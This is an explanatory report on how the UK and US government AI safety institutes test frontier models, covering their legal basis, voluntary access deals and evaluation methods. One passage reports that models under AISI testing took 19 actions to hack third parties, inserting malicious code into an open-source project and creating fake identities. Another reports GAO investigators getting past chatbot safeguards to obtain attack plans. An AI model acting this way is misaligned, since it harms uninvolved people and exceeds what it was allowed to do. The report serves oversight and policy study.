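# Government AI safety institutes as reviewers, advisers or adjudicators of frontier models

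## The two institutes and the three roles they might play

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) are government bodies that test frontier models, the general-purpose AI models that are among the most capable when released. Developers, the companies that train and release these models, often give the institutes access before public release under voluntary agreements. AISI is part of the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the measurement and standards agency of the US Department of Commerce.

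A developer that wants to release a powerful model usually states that the model is safe enough. Staff at the two institutes examine the evidence for such statements and sometimes find weaknesses in it. What happens next depends on the institute's role. That role is less obvious than a drug regulator's, because neither institute began with a law that defined its powers.

### Founding, names and legal basis

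Both institutes date from the first days of November 2023, when the UK government hosted the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. Ministers presented the UK institute as the successor to the country's Frontier AI Taskforce. In *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the UK government gave it the mission of minimising "surprise to the UK and humanity from rapid and unexpected advances in AI". It was to evaluate advanced systems, do basic safety research, and pass information between companies, governments and the public. The case for a state body was that most testing of the leading models took place inside the companies that made them, where outsiders could not verify the results, and that tests bearing on national security require secret knowledge that only governments hold.

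The American institute followed during the same summit, while Vice President Kamala Harris and Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo were in Britain. In *Department of Commerce to Establish U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2023), the U.S. Department of Commerce announced that NIST would lead the US AI Safety Institute, which would help the department carry out duties President Biden had assigned it in an executive order a few days earlier. The department wanted standards for testing models and authenticating AI-generated content, and test environments for outside researchers. It also promised to coordinate with the British.

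Both institutes have been renamed. In February 2025 the UK government renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, said that it would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as cyber-attacks and chemical and biological weapons, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. This was narrower than the founding plan of 2023, in which the government listed four areas for early evaluation: misuse by malicious actors, societal impacts (including biased outputs and effects on democracy), the strength of safeguards, and loss of human control.

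The American change came four months later and went further. In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), Lutnick announced that the US AI Safety Institute would become CAISI, and complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". The new remit still included testing models, with a focus on "demonstrable risks" such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. It dropped standards for authenticating AI-generated content and added assessments of foreign adversaries' systems and the state of international competition. CAISI was also told to represent US interests abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology. It is therefore responsible both for testing American models for dangerous capabilities and for defending the American industry against foreign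 rules.

CAISI received its third name in autumn 2026. On 29 September President Trump signed an executive order making "Super Intelligence" the federal government's preferred term for AI, as reported in *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'* (Compton, 2026). The new term covers whatever federal law already defines as artificial intelligence, according to the passage of the order quoted in Business Today's *'AI is like fake news'*. By the next day NIST had added the term to its 2017 topic page, *Super intelligence*. Before early November, CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. The centre's own page, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, lists the same six tasks as in June 2025, but it replaces "AI" with "SI" and refers to "NIST staff" where Lutnick's department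 had named NIST's Information Technology Laboratory. The older abbreviation, CAISI, remains more familiar.

The renaming was easy because little law constrained it. A policy paper, not an Act of Parliament, set out AISI's mission and functions, so ministers can rewrite them. CAISI began as a means of carrying out Biden's executive order, and has continued as a unit of NIST since Trump revoked that order in January 2025. In June 2026 FedScoop noted that the centre still lacked formal authorization from Congress.

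In late June 2026 the House Science Committee voted unanimously for a bill by Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, that would write the centre into statute and rename it again, as the Center for AI Security and Innovation. None of the AI bills the committee cleared that summer had reached the House floor by mid-September, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026).

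The House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026) is only a proposal, but it shows how much power the centre's supporters in Congress had in mind. The centre would test models through voluntary agreements, as it does now, and could do classified as well as unclassified work. Its director could send assessments and recommendations straight to the National Security Council, the president's forum for security policy, but would gain no regulatory, rulemaking or enforcement authority. No federal, state, local or Tribal government could use information a company gave the centre to regulate that company's related activities, and the centre could not publish such information without the company's consent.

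### Money and staff

Congress appropriated up to $10 million for CAISI for fiscal 2026, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The Associated Press gave the same annual figure in *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (November 2026) and said it was about one-eighth of the British budget, which implies roughly $80 million a year for AISI. The gap is awkward for the US government because most of the leading developers are American companies.

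Staff numbers are less certain. The trade body SIIA said that AISI had ten times CAISI's staff and ten times its funding, in a statement that the Office of Senator Young published in support of a related Senate bill. SIIA was lobbying for more support for CAISI, so its round figures may be exaggerated, but its funding ratio is not far from the AP's. The House bill gives another rough indication of scale, as it would let the Commerce Secretary appoint at most 15 scientists, engineers and other specialists outside the ordinary federal rules on hiring and pay.

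The committee's text would authorize $20 million a year for fiscal 2027 through 2032, but that is only a ceiling, and Congress would still have to appropriate the money each year. Obernolte called $20 million "insufficient" for the centre's duties, according to Roll Call, and proposed $100 million, then withdrew the amendment because nobody yet knew the right number. He also proposed lifting the cap on specialist hires, but withdrew that proposal too.

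An institute that cannot afford to test a developer's claim has to take the developer's word for it, whatever its legal powers. But its budget does not determine whether it is a reviewer, an adviser or an adjudicator. An institute may have no say over a release despite a large budget, or could in principle hold a veto with a small one.

### What a developer claims, and how one tests it

Suppose a company is about to release a model and says that, with its safeguards on, the model gives novices no useful help in making a chemical weapon. This is a *safety claim*, a developer's statement that a model, with its safeguards, is safe enough for a stated use. The *safeguards* are the measures that stop the model from giving harmful help. They include refusals that the developer has trained into the model and classifiers, which are separate programs that scan requests and answers and block the dangerous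 ones.

A *jailbreak* is a way of getting past the safeguards, such as wording that hides what the user wants. A narrow jailbreak unlocks a specific behaviour, while a universal one unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviour. The company's claim might still hold if a narrow jailbreak yields one isolated fact. But if a novice could copy a universal jailbreak from a web forum, the safeguards would no longer protect against that novice, and the claim would depend entirely on what the model knows.

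If the company sets out why its claim is true, it writes a *safety case*, a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough in a stated setting. Engineers in older industries such as nuclear power have long written them. Here the argument might run as follows. The model knows enough chemistry to be of some help, so safety depends on the safeguards. The safeguards block nearly all dangerous requests. Breaking them takes more skill and patience than a novice has. When somebody breaks them, the company notices quickly and fixes the gap. Each step needs its own evidence, and because the later steps depend on the earlier ones, a single bad step can invalidate the whole case.

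Much of that evidence comes from *pre-deployment evaluation*, the testing of a model before its public release. Suppose the company gives 80 people without training in chemistry a harmless task that stands in for the dangerous one. Six of the 40 who use the model finish, compared with four of the 40 who use ordinary web search. The company concludes that the model gave no useful help, while a sceptic points out that 50% more people finished with it. The trial is too small to show whether the model helps, because a difference of two people could easily be luck. Meanwhile, an outside team finds a universal jailbreak after 60 hours of expert work.

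Testing can help establish whether the claim is true, for example through a larger trial or a check on whether novices can repeat the jailbreak. It cannot settle how much help counts as "useful", or whether 60 hours of expert effort is a sufficient barrier, because those are decisions about acceptable risk. The UK government conceded part of this at the outset, when it warned that evaluations may be unable to find the full limits of a model's capabilities or to give assurance that safeguards work.

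### Reviewer, adviser, adjudicator

The three roles an institute might play differ in who makes those decisions. A *reviewer* tests or criticises a safety claim and reports what it found. An *adviser* recommends what to do, but someone else decides. An *adjudicator* decides whether to accept or reject the claim, and its decision binds the developer. To tell which role an institute plays, we can ask who may demand evidence, who judges it, and whom the judgement binds.

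| Role | Who may demand evidence | Who judges it | Whom the judgement binds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer | Nobody; the developer chooses what to share | The reviewer assesses the evidence, but the developer decides whether its claim stands | Nobody |
| Adviser | The adviser can ask; only the decision-maker may be able to insist | The adviser forms a view and recommends; the decision-maker decides | Nobody, until the decision-maker acts on it |
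| Adjudicator | The adjudicator | The adjudicator, against a standard | The developer |

The chemical-weapon claim illustrates each row. If the institute is a reviewer, the company sends it a version of the model and the trial records it chooses to share. The institute reports that the trial was too small and that a universal jailbreak exists. The company may then repair the safeguards, or it may decide that 60 hours is a sufficient barrier and release the model on schedule.

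As an adviser, the institute would go further and recommend holding the release until the classifiers block the jailbreak and a larger trial is complete. It might advise the company or a minister. The recipient would decide how much weight to give the advice, which could have a great deal of force if the recipient is a minister with powers of her own.

An adjudicator could require the full trial data, including any runs the company left out. It would apply its own standard for "useful help", find that the company had not met it, and reject the claim. The company could appeal or try again with better evidence, but it could not lawfully release the model in the meantime.

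A body can meet one of these tests without meeting another. Accident investigators in many countries, for example, can compel evidence but only make recommendations. An institute whose findings a company always acts on has influence, but it is still a reviewer if the company remains free to ignore the next report. If a government department forbids a release based on an institute's findings, the department is the adjudicator.

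Other industries already have real adjudicators. The AP drew a comparison with car safety, where the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration crashes vehicles, publishes the data and prescribes national standards. The clearest recent example for AI is a bill that Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced on 10 November 2026, which MeriTalk described in *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. The bill would assign evaluation to the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals-intelligence service, rather than to CAISI. Developers would have to give the NSA their most powerful models before release, together with information about training, safety tests and deployment plans. The agency would have 30 days to evaluate a model, with a possible 30 more, and release would generally depend on the developer carrying out its recommendations. If the government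 missed its deadline, the developer could release the model anyway.

Under their founding texts, neither institute is an adjudicator. The UK government wrote that AISI "is not a regulator", that its evaluations would not aim to designate any system as safe, and that it would hold no responsibility for release decisions. CAISI's remit refers to voluntary agreements and voluntary standards. But these texts define only the institutes' formal authority. Their influence could extend further, because companies have reasons to stay on good terms with a government tester and other parts of government have powers that the institutes lack.

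That account leaves three questions open. Can an institute reject a developer's safety claim in a way the developer has to take into account? What leverage does it have if the developer can refuse it access? Who acts when its staff find a problem?

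## Voluntary access agreements and the leverage they leave

Neither AISI nor CAISI has the power to demand an unreleased model. Their staff test what developers choose to hand over, on terms the two sides negotiate mostly in private.

### From Bletchley to the first refusals

On 2 November 2023, the second day of the Bletchley summit, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak announced "a historic agreement" under which governments and companies would test models before and after release. He said companies should not "mark their own homework", according to Information Age's *Bletchley Park AI summit takeaways*. The UK government's press release announced a "ground-breaking plan on AI safety testing".

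The text behind these announcements is weaker. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), the chair's statement of the session's conclusions, lists ten companies, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. They and the governments present "recognised the importance" of collaborating on tests, acknowledged that new models need rigorous assessment before and after deployment, and expressed a "shared ambition" to put the session's outcomes into practice. No company promised to hand over a model. According to *At UK's AI Summit developers and govts agree on testing*, a news report from the summit, Sunak and the companies agreed only on "the principle" of such assessment.

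The participants also gave each government a role in seeing that outsiders test the models "developed within their countries". That suited Washington better than London, since most of the leading developers are American. The statement preserved other governments' right to protect their citizens from models deployed in their countries, but its wording could give some support to an American company that preferred to deal only with its own government.

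Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic apparently went further. According to *Safety first?* (2024), by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that studies data and AI, they committed before the summit to give AISI access to their latest models ahead of release. The institute cited press reports that, by May 2024, three of the four had not provided the access AISI had requested, but it did not say which three.

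AISI gave a more positive account the same month in its *Fourth progress report*. The institute's chair wrote of "real engagement from the leading companies" on pre-deployment testing, and said that staff had tested one frontier model before its release. Both accounts could be true, because a company can hold serious talks about access for months without granting any. But testing one model in the first half-year fell well short of what the four companies had reportedly promised. The results AISI published that May came from publicly available models, which it could test without permission.

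Access then improved with at least one developer. MeriTalk reported that Anthropic shared Claude 3.5 Sonnet with AISI before launching it in June 2024, and that AISI completed its tests and shared the results.

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025. In August, sixty British parliamentarians signed an open letter, organised by the campaign group PauseAI, accusing Google DeepMind of breaking the safety commitments it had made at the 2024 Seoul AI summit. They objected that the company had released the model without publishing details of its safety testing, and critics asked whether AISI had received the model before the public did. Google replied that it was keeping its commitments and that AISI was among the model's outside testers. This did not establish when AISI received the model, since the reply could be true even if the tests began after release. Tests that begin after release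 can still find flaws, but they cannot prevent harm that occurs before the flaws are found.

### The American agreements and their missing terms

NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* announced the US institute's first agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, on 29 August 2024. Each company signed a memorandum of understanding, which Jackson (2024), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*, described as not legally binding. According to the American National Standards Institute's *Supporting AI Safety, U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements* (2024), the US institute would receive "major new models" before and after public release and work with each company on ways to measure and reduce risks. It also planned to join AISI in suggesting safety improvements to the two developers.

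On 5 May 2026 CAISI added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing With Google DeepMind* also says that the earlier partnerships "have been renegotiated" to reflect the Commerce Secretary's directives and the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* reports that a spokesperson confirmed the OpenAI and Anthropic deals were continuing under updated memoranda. The two American announcements therefore cover five developers, but not Amazon Web Services, Meta, Mistral or Inflection, all of which took part at Bletchley.

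CAISI disclosed more about its activity than about the terms of its agreements. It had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on advanced models that were still unreleased. Developers "frequently" supplied models with reduced or removed safeguards. The agreements supported testing in classified environments, and staff from other parts of government could take part through the TRAINS Taskforce, an interagency group of experts on AI and national security that CAISI convenes. CAISI wanted the agreements to support information-sharing and "voluntary product improvements", and to help the government clearly understand what AI systems could do.

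The memoranda do not appear to be public, and the announcements leave out the terms that matter most in a disagreement. CAISI did not say how many days before release a developer must share a model, whether a developer may veto publication, what CAISI may tell other agencies, or how either side can withdraw. The May announcement does not include the 30-day access window found in later US policy. The phrase "major new models" is also open to dispute, because a company might regard a substantial upgrade as a minor one.

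*Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a report from the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a London defence think tank, gives some idea of what such contracts might contain. It recommends that developers and outside testers agree on an expiry date for access, protection of intellectual property, and destruction of data afterwards. It also recommends that testers notify the developer of dangerous dual-use capabilities within a fixed number of hours. These proposals are for private evaluators, and the public record does not show whether CAISI's agreements contain anything similar.

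Secrecy about the agreements' terms makes the institutes' silence hard for outsiders to interpret. If CAISI publishes nothing about a new model, its staff may have found no problem, or found one and reported it privately. They may also have received the model too late to test it, or never received it.

### Kinds of access

RUSI describes testers' access to a model using a three-level scale devised by earlier researchers. With black-box access, the lowest level, a tester sends requests and reads the answers, with only basic documentation. Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as the probabilities the model assigns to possible next words, and may let the tester *fine-tune* the model, which means training it a little further on chosen examples. White-box access covers everything, including the *weights* (the numbers that make up the trained model), the training data and the developer's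 internal findings.

More access to a model allows better tests. Hurel and colleagues associate black-box access with basic assurance and detecting vulnerabilities, grey-box access with better elicitation of a model's capabilities, and white-box access with what are probably the most accurate risk assessments. They also report other researchers' objections that black-box testers can try only a limited number of requests, can bias the result by how they word them, and may mistake the cause of an answer because they don't know the model's design.

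The table sets out what four kinds of access could contribute to testing the chemical-weapon claim.

| Kind of access | What a tester could find out | What would remain uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary queries | Whether the public version refuses, and whether known jailbreaks work on it | Whether a refusal hides dangerous knowledge or plain ignorance |
| A model with reduced safeguards | How much chemistry the model knows and can apply | Whether the public version would block that help |
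| Details of the safeguards | Which requests the classifiers examine, where gaps are likely, and how the company responds to an alert | Whether a novice could find the same gap without those details |
| Classified testing | Whether an answer solves a step that government experts know to be difficult | Outsiders cannot check the finding, because the reasons are secret |

The kinds of access work best in combination. If a model with its safeguards removed fails even simple chemistry tasks, it hardly matters how strong its classifiers are. If it performs well, the claim that it is safe depends entirely on the safeguards, and the tester needs to know how they work. When a developer allows only ordinary queries, the tester cannot separate what the model is capable of from how well its safeguards work.

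In 2024, according to the Ada Lovelace Institute, Britain's AISI could usually only prompt a model through an API (an interface for requests from other programs) and could not see the training data. The Ada Lovelace Institute also warned of a "bait-and-switch", in which AISI tests one version and the public receives another. This can happen without bad faith, because developers keep changing a model until shortly before release, and a small change can override a safety feature. The earlier an institute tests a model, the more likely that model is to differ from the released version, so an institute that presses for early access gives up some certainty about the final product.

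Developers have security reasons to limit access. Hurel and colleagues use an access-risk matrix to rate the dangers of each type of access. Permission to alter a model's internals carries the highest risk overall, since it could be misused to remove safety features or insert hidden faults. They rate permission to read the internals as a high risk for theft of the model. Ordinary queries are among the least risky types of access, but they still get a high rating for jailbreaks and a medium one for theft, because a rival can train a copy on a large number of the model's answers.

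RUSI calls the ratings indicative. They are expert judgements from workshops and consultations with 39 people, some from frontier developers, and Google supported the project. The study excludes access by government regulators, so it does not cover classified testing by CAISI. A government with secure facilities might be a safer host for a model's weights than a small evaluation company, though it would also be a more attractive target for foreign spies.

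The matrix may help explain why models with reduced safeguards became a common compromise. The company can switch off the classifiers and refusals for the tester's account while keeping the weights on its own computers. The tester learns what the model can do, and the company avoids the most serious theft risk.

The compromise caused problems in British tests in 2026. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that AISI researchers deliberately gave models internet access, and the models took 19 actions to try to hack third parties. The models tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project and created fake online identities. A source told Axios that the companies had not fully aligned on testing procedures and safeguards, so each side had its own idea of how internet-enabled tests would run. By summer 2026, AISI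 had access well beyond the prompting of 2024, but the rules for using it were not all settled.

### What each side can offer or threaten

A developer's most obvious leverage is refusing access, but it seldom needs to refuse outright. It can send the model late, limit the number of queries, or withhold details of its safeguards. If an institute expects two weeks with a model and gets one, the developer can still call this cooperation, and the institute's staff may decide that a week is better than nothing. Complaining in public would also risk their access to the next model.

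Publication is the closest thing the institutes have to an enforcement power. A damaging report can worry customers, investors and legislators, but only if the agreement lets the institute publish it. An institute could also publish a list of which developers shared which models, and how many days before release. This would put pressure on developers not to refuse or delay access, without revealing commercial secrets.

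The institutes can also offer companies secret knowledge, which was the basis of the UK government's case for a state tester. A company cannot easily learn at which step past weapons programmes failed, so it may not know which of its model's answers are dangerous. This gives it a reason to cooperate that does not depend on goodwill. That reason grows stronger as models become more capable. It is strongest in the security fields on which both institutes now concentrate, while on bias or consumer harm an institute has much less to offer.

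A developer can tell customers that a government tested its model, and an institute that can say it tests all the leading models looks worth funding. Both therefore have some reputational interest in continuing the arrangement, even when a test goes badly.

Procurement is a stronger lever. A company that hopes to sell AI to the government has an obvious reason to stay on good terms with the government's testers, and MeriTalk noted that CAISI's May 2026 agreements came amid Pentagon deals with major technology companies. But CAISI does not award those contracts, and its announcement does not make testing a condition of winning one.

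Both sets of American agreements came when tougher rules were under discussion. Reuters' *OpenAI, Anthropic sign deals with US govt for AI research and testing* (2024) noted that California legislators might vote that same week on a broad AI regulation bill. The May 2026 agreements became public a day after reports that the Trump administration was considering pre-clearance of new models, according to Axios. Negotiations presumably began well before either announcement, so the timing does not prove that the threat of regulation produced the deals, but it is consistent with the idea that companies find voluntary testing more attractive when the alternative is compulsory. British proposals to compel access could have the same effect.

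A voluntary agreement can also weaken the case for a law. SC Media's *OpenAI, Anthropic to give model access to NIST's AI Safety Institute* reported that when OpenAI signed in 2024, its chief executive, Sam Altman, said it was important that testing "happens at the national level". He did not mention California. But an agreement with a national institute that cannot block a release was less demanding than most alternatives, and a company opposed to state regulation could cite it as proof that none was needed.

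### A bargaining illustration

A simple calculation shows how these pressures interact. All of its numbers are invented. Suppose a developer expects a benefit *b* from sharing a model, in the form of free expert testing and credit with the government. Sharing also causes a delay that costs *d*. There is a chance *q* that the institute reports an adverse finding, which would cost the developer *c* in lost sales and extra work. The developer shares if

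*b* > *d* + *q* × *c*

which is the same as saying that *q* must be below (*b* − *d*) / *c*.

With *b* = 10, *d* = 2 and *c* = 30, the developer shares only if *q* is below 8/30, or about 0.27. If it thinks there is a one-in-three chance of bad news, it keeps the model to itself.

Suppose the institute promises confidentiality, and the developer loses only 10 from an adverse finding because customers never hear of it. The limit on *q* rises to 8/10, or 0.8. A government could get almost the same result by imposing a penalty of 15 on developers that refuse to share. With *c* back at 30, the developer shares if *q* is below (8 + 15)/30, or about 0.77.

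The limit matters because a developer usually knows something about its own model. Suppose ten models have chances of a serious flaw that rise in steps of 0.1 from 0.05 to 0.95, so that on average five of them have one. For simplicity, suppose also that the institute finds every flaw in any model it receives.

| Arrangement | Highest *q* at which the developer shares | Models shared, out of ten | Flaws found on average, out of five |
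|---|---|---|---|
| No confidentiality or penalty | 0.27 | 3 | 0.45 |
| Confidentiality (*c* = 10) | 0.80 | 8 | 3.2 |
| Penalty of 15 for refusing | 0.77 | 8 | 3.2 |

In the first arrangement, the institute sees mostly sound models and misses over 90% of the flaws. An outsider who looked only at the institute's record would get far too favourable an impression of the industry.

Confidentiality and the penalty bring in the same eight models, but confidentiality leaves the developer with less reason to fix what the institute finds, because most of the harm from a bad report came from the public reaction. With the penalty, a finding still hurts the developer. However, the penalty needs a government willing to impose it, while an institute can offer confidentiality on its own.

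The calculation leaves out that developers deal with the institutes repeatedly, and a developer that refuses access this year may want help next year. Sharing a model may also reveal a flaw early enough to fix it before release, which would raise *b* for the models most likely to have one. This gives a worried developer a reason to share, especially if there is still enough time for repairs.

### Whether dependence softens criticism

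If an institute needs a developer's permission to test the developer's next model, its staff may hesitate to embarrass the company over the current one. The best evidence for this concern comes from independent researchers who need access to companies' models. Mozilla's *External researcher access to closed foundation models* (2024), a study of six developers including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, describes the developers as "gatekeepers" that can favour research which fits their own priorities or is "less commercially threatening". Similarly, evaluators told the Ada Lovelace Institute that current tests suit companies better than they suit the public or regulators.

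Companies that grant access voluntarily have less leverage over a government institute than over an academic, because the institute can offer them secret expertise and has the backing of a state. But CAISI must also defend American companies against foreign rules and serve as industry's main contact on testing. Those duties could discourage harsh criticism even if every company granted access unconditionally.

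The counterargument is that institutes get deeper access by cooperating. Companies will not send a model without safeguards to an organisation that they expect to publish the results without warning, and a candid private report on such a model may do more good than a public report on what a chatbot refuses to say. There is some evidence for this. In about two years, AISI went from prompting models through an API to testing models with reduced safeguards, and CAISI has tested models that the public has never seen. Criticism did not end AISI's access either. In May 2024 it reported that even basic jailbreaks defeated the safeguards of publicly available models, and within weeks it was testing Claude 3.5 Sonnet before release.

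That episode is only mildly reassuring, because AISI had criticised a group of models already on the market. Deeper access also doesn't prove that developers granted it in return for gentle treatment. Models became much better at hacking over the same two years, which gave developers their own reasons to want expert testing. The threat of regulation also rose and fell during that period.

Suppose, in the same invented example, that the institute reports only half of the flaws it finds, while an adverse report still costs the developer 30. The developer's expected cost falls by half, so it now shares any model with *q* below 0.53. That covers five of the ten models, in which the institute finds 1.25 flaws on average and reports about 0.63. The strict institute reported every flaw it found but saw only three models and reported 0.45 on average, so the softer institute reports more flaws in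 total.

But its clean reports are less reliable, because about one in seven now omits a flaw. If customers and ministers notice, the benefit of a clean report, *b*, drops. If *b* falls from 10 to 6, the limit returns to 0.27, and the institute is back to three models while reporting only half of the few flaws it finds. Softness therefore helps the institute only while nobody knows about it, which is an uncomfortable basis for a public body.

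It may be more useful to distinguish softening a finding from delaying its publication. An institute can tell a developer everything immediately, give it a fixed time to make repairs, and then publish. Security researchers already handle software flaws this way, and RUSI recommends that AI evaluators adopt similar rules. The developer would get time to protect its users but no veto over publication. It is unknown whether the American memoranda allow anything like this.

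Deeper access also makes a finding easier to dismiss. When the hacking attempts in testing became public in August 2026, an OpenAI spokesperson told Axios that the evaluations were run with reduced safeguards, under conditions that "do not reflect ordinary use". This was a fair point about the risk from the public product, but not about the model's capabilities. An institute that wants its results to count against a safety claim may therefore need to test both the version without safeguards and the one customers will use.

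### Testing without consent

A developer cannot withdraw access from a tester who does not need its permission. The simplest case is an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download. A tester can run the model on its own computers, fine-tune it and inspect its internals. This is close to white-box access, although the training data and the developer's internal records usually stay private. CAISI published an evaluation of models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek on this basis, before the halt to its public assessments.

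CAISI could criticise DeepSeek without endangering any future test. But its assessments of Chinese models are not a reliable guide to how it would write about American ones if it were free to do so, because its remit includes looking for weaknesses in foreign adversaries' systems, which gives it a political incentive to criticise them. Such testing also comes too late to affect the original release, since a developer cannot recall weights that people have already downloaded.

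A government can do less with closed models, but it can still open an account and pose as an ordinary customer. In spring 2026, the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which conducts investigations for Congress, tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok this way without telling the developers. It did so at the request of Senator Maggie Hassan, a New Hampshire Democrat, and published the results on 18 November as *Artificial Intelligence*.

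GAO investigators chose four AI products using survey and web-traffic data, then randomly assigned two to each of two scenarios, MeriTalk reported. The scenarios were a bombing meant to cause mass casualties and an attack on the electrical grid meant to cause economic harm. Safeguards on every platform activated, refusing requests, deleting information or suspending accounts. The investigators bypassed them with common techniques and obtained usable attack information from each platform in less than 12 hours. They checked the information through research, surveillance and interviews with experts, and judged the resulting plans largely viable. GAO withheld the prompts and methods, and did not reveal which product produced which plan.

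One date in the plans did not match any scheduled event, and some answers included inaccurate maps or overlooked physical barriers, according to IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks*. GAO had also based the plans partly on outside sources and its investigators' own experience. OpenAI complained that the report did not always separate ChatGPT's contributions from the rest.

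Most importantly, Anthropic objected that GAO had no comparison group working without AI, so it could not measure *uplift*, or how much more a person can do with a model than without one. GAO accepted that a controlled comparison would be useful but said measuring any gain in speed was outside its scope. It also agreed that the tests covered a single point in time, included too few trials for statistical significance, and could not rank the four products.

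How much these concessions matter depends on what the developer claims. One successful bypass is strong evidence against a claim that safeguards reliably block attack planning, and the size of the sample hardly matters. GAO's tests provide little evidence against the more modest claim that a product gives attackers no significant advantage over a search engine. GAO noted that the information was not new. It was concerned that the products assembled the information into plans within hours, when the work might otherwise have taken weeks or months, but without a comparison group that time saving is an estimate.

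Testing covertly let GAO's investigators experience the safeguards as a real customer would. When AISI or CAISI tests a model under an agreement, the developer knows about the testing and may have exempted the account from its usual monitoring. One company suspended an investigator's account, but only after GAO's testing had ended. Two others removed parts of the chat histories, although GAO could not establish whether they had done so for safety reasons or by mistake.

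Secrecy also made the findings harder to use. Scripps News reported in *Generative AI can plan attacks, according to government report* that Anthropic had asked for more detail so it could reproduce the results and strengthen its safeguards. An institute with an agreement could have given the company the full transcripts on the day it found the problem. GAO also tested only products already on sale, and did so several months before publication. All four companies said they had improved their systems since. OpenAI said it had rerun the requests behind 325 responses on its newer GPT-6 Astra, which generally refused more often or offered safer alternatives, but nobody outside the company had verified this. SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, added that GAO had used paid American accounts, which the company treats as lower-risk than free or foreign ones.

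GAO investigator Kevin Walsh explained in FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* that GAO made no recommendations because it was reviewing private products rather than a government agency. Any pressure on the developers will have to come from Congress. Hassan, who is due to take over the Senate's homeland security committee, promised to hold one of its first hearings on AI safety and said she would look into requiring more rigorous tests.

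## What the institutes test and what the results can show

GAO's investigators could examine only the products that any customer can buy. AISI and CAISI can examine a model more deeply when its developer cooperates. Their tests fall into three kinds. Capability tests measure what the model can do when its safeguards don't interfere. Safeguard tests measure how much effort it takes to bypass the model's refusals and classifiers. Conduct tests examine what the model does unprompted, such as whether it follows its instructions when breaking them would make a task easier.

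Most safety claims need more than one kind of evidence. The chemical-weapon claim, for example, needs tests of both capability and safeguards. Conduct matters most when a model works as an *agent*, because it can then cause harm that its user never asked for. An agent carries out a long task by itself, running programs and choosing each next step.

The AI Security Institute (AISI) published its first tests in April 2024. They covered cyber-attacks, chemistry and biology, safeguards, and autonomous systems. AISI also released Inspect, its software for running such tests, for anyone to use. Later that year the British and American institutes jointly tested two models before release: an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and OpenAI's o1. According to AISI, they published the results on 19 November and 18 December. In July 2026 they jointly assessed the cyber capabilities of the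 Chinese model Kimi K3 and found that it trailed the leading closed American models. But CAISI has halted its public assessments, so most of what outsiders know about the institutes' methods comes from AISI.

### One evaluation from start to finish

On 1 December 2026 AISI published a capability test of two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and the newer GPT-6.2 Astra. It chose to study the risk that an AI system might take control of a company's computer network without human help. AISI wanted to see whether a model could find a way through a carefully designed network in which nobody had deliberately left one (*Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra*, 2026).

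AISI used to rely on adapted versions of public "capture-the-flag" puzzles, in which a player exploits a weakness in a system to find a hidden string of text. *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025) explains that these puzzles were too simple and unrealistic for advanced models, and gave little idea of how defenders monitor a network. AISI therefore began to build its own *cyber ranges*, simulated networks that a model can attack without harming anyone, based on its analysis of how AI might cause damage.

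The newest range, Zero Energy, simulates a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI spent five months building it with the security firm SpecterOps. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the UK's cyber-defence agency, reviewed the design and found no complete route to the target, according to Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*. AISI predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve the range, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

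AISI tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November, with its cyber safeguards disabled so that they would not hide what the model could do.

The next stage is *elicitation*, the effort to draw out everything a model can do. The agents received an objective and a computer with standard security-testing software, but no hints about how to reach the objective. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run lasted 15.4 hours, cost $168 and used 73.1 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

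Large token budgets matter because a model that fails with a small budget may succeed with a larger one, so even an honest tester can make a capable model look harmless by using too few tokens. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that when AISI tested the Anthropic model in April 2026, its performance was still rising at the limit of 100 million tokens per run.

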